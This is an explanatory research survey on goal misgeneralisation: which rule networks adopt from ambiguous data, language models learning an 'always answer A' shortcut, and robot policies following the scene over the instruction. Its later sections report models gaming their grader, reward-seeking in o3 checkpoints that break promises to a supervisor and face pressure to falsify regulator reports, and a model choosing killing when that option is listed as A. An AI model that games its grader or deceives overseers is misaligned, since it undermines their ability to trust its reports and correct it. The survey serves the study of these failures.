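Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two new strings. If Alice sends the answers of the first rule, the network gives the first answer a probability of 0.5 and, after retraining, the second a probability of 0.99. The message is then 0.69 + 0.01 = 0.70 nats long. If she sends the answers of the second rule, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.6, and the message is 3.00 + 0.51 = 3.51 nats long. The first message is shorter, so the network is biased towards the first rule. Message length reflects both how closely the network already follows a rule and how quickly it learns the rule from further examples.

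In the actual experiment, Alice's messages each covered four answers. The table shows the results for 100 runs of each network.

| Network | Runs always choosing the middle letter | Runs always choosing the fifth letter | Length for middle letter (nats) | Length for fifth letter (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% | 31.04 | 61.84 |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% | 26.32 | 57.20 |
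| Convolutional | 0% | 100% | 202.64 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.84 | 35.04 |

The convolutional network and the transformer made opposite choices. The LSTM without attention had a preference that description length reveals but the run counts barely show. Kharitonov and Chaabouni also varied the networks' size across all their tasks, and the preferred rule changed in only 3 of 136 settings. The strength of a preference was less stable. Without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, only 5 per cent of the transformers chose the middle letter every time.

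Convolution may not fully explain the difference. The convolutional network learned a separate vector for each position in the string, whereas the transformer used fixed position vectors. The learned vectors may have made the linear rule easier to find, since that rule depends entirely on absolute position. The convolutional network also had an attention layer.

On another task, convolutional networks and transformers behaved alike. After training on a single example that mapped 40 copies of one letter to 40 copies of another, almost all of them produced 40 letters whatever the length of the new input, whereas almost all the LSTMs produced as many letters as they received.

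### A third rule that nobody had tested

Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, noticed that a network could also fit the four training examples with a third rule, by counting the letters and outputting the rarer one. In all of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's test strings, the rarer letter was exactly in the middle, so counting always gave the same answer as the hierarchical rule. Wilson and Frank moved the rarer letter to other positions.

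| New string | Middle letter | Fifth letter | Rarer letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabaa | b | a | b |
| abaaa | a | a | b |

This experiment used the same kinds of network with the same settings. Of 100 transformers, 79 followed the counting rule on every test string, and none followed the hierarchical rule. The convolutional networks still mostly followed the linear rule, and 84 of them did so every time.

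The two studies interpret the transformers' behaviour differently, but their data are compatible. Kharitonov and Chaabouni correctly found that transformers avoid the linear rule. They inferred a hierarchical bias because the hierarchical rule was the only other one they considered. Description length couldn't have distinguished the hierarchical rule from the counting rule, because it depends only on the answers that Alice sends, and both rules gave identical answers to the study's test strings.

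Counting is also an easy rule to implement with attention. If a layer gives every letter the same weight, its output is

$$z=\frac{n_a v_a+n_b v_b}{n_a+n_b},$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of each letter and $v_a$ and $v_b$ are their values (leaving position aside). The network can read the proportions directly from $z$. Wilson and Frank did not test whether their transformers worked this way.

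To induce a hierarchical preference, the models were trained on 40 nested strings whose different lengths ruled out the linear rule, but all 100 transformers then followed the counting rule. Making short strings more common, as they are in natural language, moved the convolutional networks and LSTMs towards the hierarchical rule, but 95 of the transformers still followed the counting rule every time. When all lengths were equally common, adding brackets to show the nesting, as in [b[a[b]a]b], led 74 convolutional networks to always choose the middle letter. But the brackets also introduced a new shortcut, since only the middle letter has an opening bracket just before it and a closing bracket just after it.

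A test between two rules can rule one out without showing that the network has learned the other. Similarly, some of the maze agents that seemed to prefer yellow objects to lines may have been unable to detect the red line in the colour channel they used.

The size of a test can mislead too. Kharitonov and Chaabouni taught networks to translate 40 symbols and to repeat the translation three times after the word "thrice", but showed "thrice" with only some of the symbols. When they showed it with 36, 75 per cent of the convolutional networks applied it correctly to all four remaining symbols. Wilson and Frank used 100 symbols and tested about 50 of them, however many examples the networks had seen. None of their convolutional networks with 36 examples was right every time, although repeating the translation three times was still the most common response.

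### Longer training and a different objective

Transformers first seemed strongly biased towards the linear rule in English. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) tested transformers on McCoy and colleagues' question task, and the median run followed the hierarchical rule in only 0.03 per cent of the new questions. If the transformers that avoided the linear rule in strings of letters did so by counting, the two results are compatible, because counting words doesn't determine which auxiliary to move.

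Petty and Frank stopped training once the networks did well on ordinary examples. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for 300,000 steps. Accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off early, but the transformers kept getting better at sentences that separate the rules. Average accuracy reached 80 per cent on tasks where earlier studies had reported less than 20 per cent. Among transformers with two to ten layers, those of medium depth switched to the hierarchical rule most often, while the shallowest and deepest seldom did.

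Training time can't be the full explanation, because the training objective had changed as well. Petty and Frank's networks learned only to produce the question. Those of Murty and colleagues were language models, which learn to predict every word, including the words of the original statement. For a sequence $s_1,\dots,s_n$ in which the question starts at word $m$, the two objectives minimise

$$-\sum_{i=m}^{n}\ln p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

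*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on five grammatical tasks, with equally long training for each task. Only language modelling led to strong hierarchical generalisation on all five. On English questions, it averaged about 76 per cent, while a transformer with the same layout trained to predict only the question reached at most 60 per cent at any size tested. A recurrent GRU also learned the hierarchical rule when trained as a language model, but not when trained only to produce the question. So in this task, the objective influenced the choice of rule more than the difference between recurrence and attention did.

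Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical rule is simpler for a language model because one tree-based grammar can account for all the words, while linear rules would need a separate regularity for each dependency. To test this, they wrote hierarchical and linear grammars for their data and compared how well each balanced brevity against fit. Transformers generalised hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar had the better balance, but not in a case where the linear grammar had it. This correlation across a few datasets supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

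They also found that a network can contain both rules. After 15,000 training steps, one language model followed the hierarchical rule on 30 per cent of new questions. Switching off some of its attention heads, without changing any weights, raised this to 100 per cent. Switching off a different set lowered it to zero, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 100 per cent. Both subnetworks usually remained to the end of training, even as the whole model came to follow the hierarchical rule more often. When the researchers supplemented the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that only the hierarchical rule could explain, they could no longer find a subnetwork that followed the linear rule. An ambiguous training set can therefore leave the unwanted rule inside a network that appears to have learned the right one.

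### What the other sentences teach

The statements that the models copy strongly influence how they form questions. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers with 50 seeds on each of several mixtures of questions and statements. All the questions fitted both rules, and only the copied statements varied. When none of the statements had a clause interrupting the main one, no model learned the hierarchical rule. When all of them did, the models strongly favoured it. Unlike the CoinRun levels with moved coins, these statements did not show that the unwanted rule was wrong for the task itself, because copying a sentence doesn't reveal which verb to move in a question. But keeping track of which subject belongs to which verb helps the model predict the sentence's words.

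The variety of the statements also mattered. With fewer than five sentence structures, models learned to handle those structures but not others. With at least 50, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule. In between, accuracy on the new questions rose and fell during training, even though accuracy on ordinary questions was stable. Mixing interrupted and uninterrupted statements also made training less stable, and the runs that stabilised ended with one rule or the other.

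Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models from 80 random seeds in each setting and found a similar split. When 10 per cent of the relevant sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, some models never followed it and others followed it on 80 to 100 per cent of new questions. Even when all of those sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, a few models chose the linear one.

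Because of this split, average accuracy can be misleading. With 90 per cent of the sentences favouring the hierarchical rule, most of Zhao and colleagues' three-layer models scored around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero. Seven models that always follow the hierarchical rule and three that never do would have the same average as ten models that each score 70 per cent.

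### Changing the bias with a small edit

Limiting the internal values of an LSTM changed its choice of rule, and other small edits to a network's design can also change its bias. Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for such edits automatically in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025). They replaced a network's activation function, the simple curve it applies to each internal value, with an adjustable line through about 50 points. An inner loop trained the network with the line fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the line to improve accuracy on examples held out from training. Each round used new starting weights so that the learned function would work in any network of the same design.

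The search hardly improved on ReLU, the standard activation function, when small fully connected networks classified images. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at something very close to GeLU, a smooth variant that engineers already use. When the networks instead had to give the class of the same images as a number on a scale, irregular functions that allow sharper changes in the output did clearly better. On 16 tabular datasets, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, the learned functions closed the gap. Teney and colleagues also report that different activation functions can steer a network towards different features of an image when more than one predicts the label.

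In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (July 2026), Teney, Jiang and colleagues applied the method to transformers. They replaced the GeLU function and the exponential that turns the match between a query and a key into an attention weight. They optimised the replacements for one task at a time, froze them, and trained new transformers from scratch. On adding four-digit numbers and on nested arithmetic, the new designs learned two to three times as fast as a standard transformer. On some tasks, the large differences between seeds disappeared.

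The copying task is closest to a choice between rules. The transformers learned to repeat sequences of 2 to 10 symbols, which leaves open what they should do with longer ones. The standard design failed completely on unseen lengths. Alibi, an existing method of encoding position, helped, and optimising the components of the Alibi transformer helped further. However, the search chose those components using sequences of up to 15 symbols, so the frozen design carried over information from longer sequences than the final models trained on. Some of what looks like the architecture's own bias was therefore learned from data.

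These improvements mostly did not transfer. A design optimised for ordinary addition helped with addition of reversed numbers, but many designs did worse than a standard transformer on other tasks. For English text and computer code, the gains were smaller and transferred much better between datasets. Changing two small functions can greatly alter what a transformer learns easily, so "the bias of transformers" is too broad a phrase. A claim about bias should at least name the activation function, the position encoding, the training objective and the rules that the test could distinguish.

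## Language models that learn a misleading cue or their grader's preferences

The transformers in those grammar experiments learned their rules from scratch. A large language model has already learned many rules from ordinary text before training on a particular task begins, so this later training partly selects among things the model can already do. The model's starting preferences therefore matter a good deal, and they come from its pretraining text as well as its architecture.

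### Two early cases

In 2022, Shah and colleagues found a case that involved no further training. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each one, a user asked for the value of an expression such as $j+o-6$, and the computer asked for the two unknown values before giving the answer. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when a user asked for $6+2$, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user told it.

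The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, and Gopher could clearly add 6 and 2. Shah and colleagues describe its misgeneralised goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. All ten dialogues fitted that goal, because every expression in them had at least one unknown.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained GPT-2, a small model even then, to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a score out of ten, and the model earned reward for writing something positive if the score was above 6 and something negative otherwise. In the basic version, the word "review" followed every score above 6 and no others, so the model could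 use the word and ignore the number.

The researchers used description length, the measure that Kharitonov and Chaabouni applied to rules, to estimate how easily GPT-2 could detect each cue. If a classifier learns to recognise a cue from a few examples, the cue has a short description length. For an intended cue $t$ and a misleading cue $s$, the comparison is

$$\frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)},$$

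which is above 1 when the intended cue is easier to detect. Across several tasks, a higher ratio went with higher reward on test prompts that contained only one of the two cues.

Cruz and colleagues then added training prompts in which the misleading cue appeared alone. When the intended cue was very easy to detect, the model needed none of these to ignore the misleading cue. It needed 1 per cent in a task about the words "film" and "movie", 5 per cent in the task with scores, and 50 per cent when the intended cue was the number of spaces. In that task, the model also began to fail on prompts with both cues, perhaps because it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt.

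The result resembles Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues' finding that image classifiers can favour an easily detected cue over a reliable one. Cruz and colleagues' result applies only to training runs that went reasonably well, since they discarded runs in which the model earned little reward on prompts with neither cue. It also does not establish what role architecture plays, because how easily a pretrained model detects a cue depends on both its architecture and its pretraining text.

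### When the correct answer is always A

Much larger language models can also learn a very crude cue. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on a version where option A was always correct. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model on the same questions with the options shuffled. The reward was accurate in both versions, but when A was always correct, solving the problem and choosing A always earned the same reward.

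They trained ten models from three families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion) and Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion). The training algorithm, GRPO, has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above that question's average. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with shuffled options.

The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent of the answers right, about what guessing would achieve. A counterpart trained on shuffled options got 67 per cent right. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, biased training raised the share of A answers from 26 to 94 per cent and cut accuracy from 82 to 31 per cent. The larger Qwen models mostly didn't rely on the shortcut and remained accurate. Size can't fully explain the difference, since the 8-billion-parameter model was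 the largest Llama model in the experiment.

The training schedule may have encouraged the shortcut. In the first stage, the models answered with only a letter. In the second, they gave the letter before their reasoning, and in the third, they reasoned first. A small model can rarely solve a word problem without writing out its working, so during the first two stages, choosing A was probably a much easier way to earn reward than doing the maths. Mishra and colleagues report no runs without the early stages, so this explanation is untested.

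Mishra and colleagues point out that the design closely resembles CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. However, the CoinRun agent had to learn its skills and its goal together, while many of the language models could already do some maths. Another difference is that choosing A takes no skill. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, it is closer to a shortcut policy, like always turning up and left in the maze, than to a shortcut reward function.

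The option labelled "A" was always listed first, so the test can't show whether the models learned to choose by position or by letter. Moving it out of first place while keeping its label would separate the two.

### Correct reasoning, wrong answer

The models' written reasoning shows that some kept the relevant skill. For example, on a problem about the price difference between two juice boxes, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly calculated 2 dollars, which was option D, but then answered A.

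Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling. They measured how often the reasoning supported the correct answer while the model chose a wrong one. A second language model judged the reasoning, and the table gives the resulting rates, averaged over the available seeds. "Retrained" models had 200 further steps of training with shuffled options.

| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with A always correct | Retrained |
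|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 22.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.4% | 8.9% | 8.1% |

The exact rates are uncertain. A stricter check, which compared only the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, found decoupling in 19.3 per cent of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers, while the judge found it in 65.9 per cent. A low rate is also hard to interpret by itself, because the model may have resisted the shortcut or may have been unable to solve the problems.

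Still, decoupling is good evidence for goal misgeneralisation as Shah and colleagues define it, since their definition requires the system to be capable of the intended task. An ordinary accuracy score would not distinguish a model that has lost its maths skills from one that does the maths and ignores the result.

### Transfer to other questions, and incomplete repair

Some models also chose A more often in subjects they had not trained on. On 50 questions about biology, computer science, logic, management and chemistry, copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 72 to 80 per cent of the time after biased training and 24 to 32 per cent after training on shuffled options. With one seed, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 34 to 82 per cent.

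Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When the killing option was A, the smaller of these two Qwen models chose it in 84 per cent of 50 attempts after biased training, compared with 4 per cent before. When they swapped the options, it never chose killing. The result comes from one question and one especially susceptible model, but the swap shows that the model was following the option's position or label rather than a preference for killing.

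Retraining on shuffled options nearly eliminated decoupling in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but left a lot of it in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Two of the smaller model's three seeds still chose A about 84 per cent of the time on the questions from other subjects, and the model still chose killing in 70 per cent of attempts when killing was option A. Two seeds of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model also chose A more than 70 per cent of the time on the other subjects. So retraining on maths can correct a model's answers in maths without removing the habit of choosing A elsewhere. The small CoinRun agents did better with a few contrary levels, but they trained on those levels from the start.

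### Alice, Bob and the selection of ready-made policies

One way to understand such results is to treat a language model as a mixture of policies, with reinforcement learning changing how often it uses each one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues deliberately built such models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before easy science questions. A policy called Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and a policy called Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the policy's name, so the researchers could see which policy the model was using.

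The researchers first fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 1,500 sample replies, half from each policy. The model then answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. Next, they trained it by reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice every time, and it refused every question with label B, although the questions were the same. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

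The researchers repeated the experiment with three other models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Label A, before | Label A, after | Label B, before | Label B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0 | 63.0 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3 | 79.1 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4 | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
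| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4 | 91.8 | 44.3 | 0.0 |

Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed a simplified version mathematically. Suppose the model uses policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, which depends on an adjustable score $\eta_i$:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ and the whole mixture earns $\bar R=\sum_j w_jr_j$, gradient ascent changes the score at the rate

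$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R).$$

Policies that earn more than the average gain weight, and those that earn less lose it. For example, suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and under label A Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns nothing. The average is 0.3, so Alice's weight rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum eventually goes to zero.

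Goal misgeneralisation usually involves policies that earn the same reward in training, such as going to the cheese and going to the corner. If policies $i$ and $j$ both earn the maximum $r^*$, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)\,(r^*-\bar R).$$

As long as the model still uses some worse policy, $\bar R$ is below $r^*$, so whichever of the two policies started with more weight gains weight relative to the other. A slight initial preference for the corner would therefore grow, even though going to the corner never earned more reward than going to the cheese. With natural gradient ascent, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities, the ratio between the two weights would stay the same. This analysis leaves out the fact that training a real network also changes the policies themselves.

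### Policies that keep failing on the next task

A larger version of the experiment had six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. After reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F, the model almost always used the one policy that answered under all three. It got about 60 per cent of the questions with those labels right and none of the others.

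Another version used years as labels. One policy answered questions up to 2024, another up to 2025 and a third up to 2026. The model initially used the 2024 policy most. Training on questions from 2025 moved it mainly to the 2025 policy, and training on questions from 2026 then moved it to the 2026 policy. Its accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. Developers who regularly retrained such a model on recent tasks would fix each year's failure only after it had appeared.

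The year experiment also includes a tie: the policies that stop at 2025 and at 2026 do equally well on 2025 questions, though only the second would have helped with 2026 questions. The researchers had included three times as many examples of the first policy in the initial fine-tuning, and it became the dominant one, as expected from the equation for tied policies.

The effect also occurs without artificial labels or names such as Alice. When Barzdukas and colleagues used two sets of questions without labels, training on one still reduced accuracy on the other to zero. In another test, the model reasoned in English when following one policy and in Chinese when following the other. Training under label B raised the use of Chinese under label A from 40 to 95 per cent, although the reward depended only on the final answer. Accuracy under label A fell from 55 to 11 per cent.

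These experiments show that successful training on one set of tasks can make a model fail on others that require the same skill. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary models. The researchers never included a policy that answered questions under both labels, so reinforcement learning had no fully correct policy to select. An ordinary language model would probably start with a strong tendency to answer under both labels. If it did, that policy would earn the same reward as Alice in training, and its greater initial weight should make reinforcement learning more likely to select it.

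### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Choosing A and answering as Alice are narrow habits. A language model could also learn a more general one, which is to work out what its grader (the program that scores its answers) will reward, and do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Like models with other proxy goals, a reward-seeking model may behave as its developers intend as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

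But this proxy is harder to remove than the end of a CoinRun level. Researchers could move the coin so that the agent got no reward for reaching the end of the level. The grader cannot provide a similar correction, because satisfying it always earns reward. If the grader makes a mistake, training even favours the reward-seeking model over one that follows its developers' intentions. The feedback is then faulty, so the failure is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralisation.

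In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their graders to detect reward-seeking. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that described the grader's preferences as fact. Stating the preferences in the prompt is unreliable, because a model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. The documents described only what people or graders preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply copy a behaviour from them.

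A single belief would not have been enough. If a model reads that its grader likes a certain style of code and then adopts it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of answers in which the first and second copies use double quotation marks, the gap in favour of the grader is

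$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

Using log-odds makes it possible to compare behaviours that were common to begin with and behaviours that were rare.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, though less than the original model had before this training.

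### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made the grader's preferences conflict with those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and with an invented European law, over three harmless choices of coding style. They fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint to cover every pair of parties in both directions.

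The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to any preference they read about. The trend was clear on short programming tasks but weaker and less consistent on two of the other main sets.

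Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the assignment only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after learning the grader's preference, when OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. The last column gives $\Delta$, calculated from these percentages.

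| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading that the grader rewarded finishing as it did afterwards, so those documents did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent figure might conclude that the model valued keeping promises. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

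Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints might just learn the documents better, or reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them. They concluded that neither explanation was adequate. But they can't rule out that something about the documents themselves favoured one party, and in some settings the models seldom recalled the documents.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models that learned to cheat on programming tests, and both also came to side more with the grader. For one choice of coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, that this matches Redwood's judgement of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

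For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the same trend. This was one small project, and Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

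### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, gives a more general account of how reinforcement learning changes behaviour. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some of a model's traits become more common in training. A trait could be asking needless questions, choosing option A or reasoning about the grader. The framework expresses the pressures on each trait as measurable quantities, so researchers can test arguments that have mostly been made in words.

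The variety of the training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a mathematical toy model, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. As an invented example, suppose a model trains for 1,000 steps and each environment has its own useful habit. With ten environments, each habit gets about 100 steps of reinforcement, but with 1,000, each gets about one. Working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy that could be reinforced in all 1,000 steps either way.

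In the toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is initially very unlikely, provided that the training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. In other words, the diversity $D$ at which reward-seeking takes over depends on its initial probability $p$ approximately as

$$D\approx c\,p^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are positive constants. If $k$ were 1, for instance, making reward-seeking ten times less likely at the start would mean that it took ten times as much variety to bring it about.

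If the hypothesis is right, it complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which is to make training more varied. A little variety mostly corrected the CoinRun agents, and shuffling the options prevents the habit of choosing A. But every environment with a grader rewards satisfying that grader, so adding environments could remove many narrow proxies while strengthening the broad proxy of satisfying the grader. The o3 results are compatible with the hypothesis but don't test it, because the checkpoints also differed in training length and Højmark and colleagues did not vary the diversity of the training separately.

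### What a comparison with other architectures would need

All the language models in these experiments are transformers, so the results can't show whether attention makes a model more likely to follow a misleading cue or its grader's preferences. But transformers can differ greatly from one another. After the same biased training, some Qwen models almost always chose A, while larger ones seldom did. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, in fine-tuning experiments with about 750 coding problems, a tendency to cheat spread to other problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. The two families differ in their training data and in details of their design, and either could explain the result.

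None of the experiments on option A, Alice and Bob, or o3 compared a transformer with another architecture. The natural comparison would be a state-space model, which processes text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer's attention can access any earlier word. The closest evidence comes from Ahuja and colleagues, who found that a recurrent network and a transformer both learned the hierarchical rule in English questions when trained as language models. This suggests that the training objective can matter more than the presence of attention, but those were small networks learning grammar, without rewards.

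A state-space model would probably not resist the simplest of these shortcuts, because always answering A requires no information from the question and so needs neither attention nor a good memory. State-space models and transformers seem more likely to differ when the model has to use its own reasoning. A transformer can look back at the number it has just calculated, while a state-space model must have kept that number in its summary. If that made the correct answer harder for the state-space model to retrieve, reinforcement learning might favour the shortcut more strongly.

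To test this, researchers would have to pretrain both kinds of model on the same text, bring them to similar accuracy on the maths problems, and then give both the same biased training with several seeds. They could also use Cruz and colleagues' method to measure how easily each pretrained model detects the intended and misleading cues. If the two architectures detected different cues more easily after the same pretraining, and each then followed the cue it detected more easily, that would be direct evidence that architecture influenced which cue each model followed.

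## Robot policies that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", into movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model already trained on large collections of pictures and text, then train it further on demonstrations. The resulting model can therefore have an ability and not use it, like the language models that learned to choose option A.

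Most parts of these policies are transformers. *Patch Policy* (2026) describes OpenVLA-OFT as combining two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP (both vision transformers), with the language model Llama 2. Two other widely tested models, π0 and π0.5, add an action expert, a smaller transformer that attends to the vision-language model's internal features and generates a short sequence of movements. Convolutional networks appear mainly in other kinds of robot policy. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) lists Gato, which uses a small ResNet to prepare images for a transformer, and Diffusion Policy, which uses a ResNet-18.

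These models learn by imitation, so they have no reward that could be correct or faulty. The nearest equivalent of a correct reward is a set of demonstrations in which the robot always follows the instruction. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation still applies.

### Completing the old task

The clearest evidence that a robot can competently pursue the wrong task comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects. In most of LIBERO, the scene alone is enough to identify the task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the scenes and changed the instructions, for example by asking for an object that had only ever been in the background. They counted how often the robot completed the new task and how often the old one. They also ran the original tasks without the instruction.

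| Model | New instruction: completed new task | New instruction: completed old task | Original tasks, with instruction | Original tasks, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 97.1% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 94.2% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 96.9% | 51.7% |

A robot that completes the old task instead of the new one has kept its skills, but it may not have been able to do the new task. In one group of scenes, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task needed. π0.5's success rate on the new tasks then rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, so it had often failed at tasks it was able to do. OpenVLA-OFT's rose only from 1.1 to 14.4 per cent, and much of its failure may be due to inability.

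The same models do use instructions when the scene doesn't show which task to do. In one part of LIBERO, all ten tasks share a single scene, and π0.5 succeeded 98.0 per cent of the time with the instruction but 10.2 per cent without it, about the rate a robot would achieve by always doing the same task.

### Cues that contradict the instruction

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (October 2026) deliberately made a visual cue match the instruction throughout training. Each experiment had two tasks, and in testing the cue matched the task the robot had not been told to do.

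The experiments used three settings. In the simulator LIBERO, the task was to pick up a bowl from one of two places, and the cue was the camera's viewpoint. In a second simulator, RoboTwin, a two-armed robot had to put a cube on a mat to the left or right, and the cue was a brown or white background. On a real two-armed robot, the task was to put a cup on the left or right, and the cue was the cup's colour. A harder version added a blue towel in the background as a second cue.

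The table shows how often each model completed the instructed task and how often it attempted the one cued by the scene when the two conflicted. The last two columns are for models trained with task scrubbing, the researchers' remedy.

| Setting and model | Instructed task | Cued task | Instructed task, scrubbed | Cued task, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LIBERO, viewpoint** | | | | |
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
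| SmolVLA, older backbone | 4% | 45% | 64% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, new action expert | 4% | 17% | 64% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 0% | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 28% |
| **RoboTwin, background** | | | | |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 0% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, new action expert | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 100% | 62% | 0% |
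| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 39% | 39% |
| **Real robot, cup colour** | | | | |
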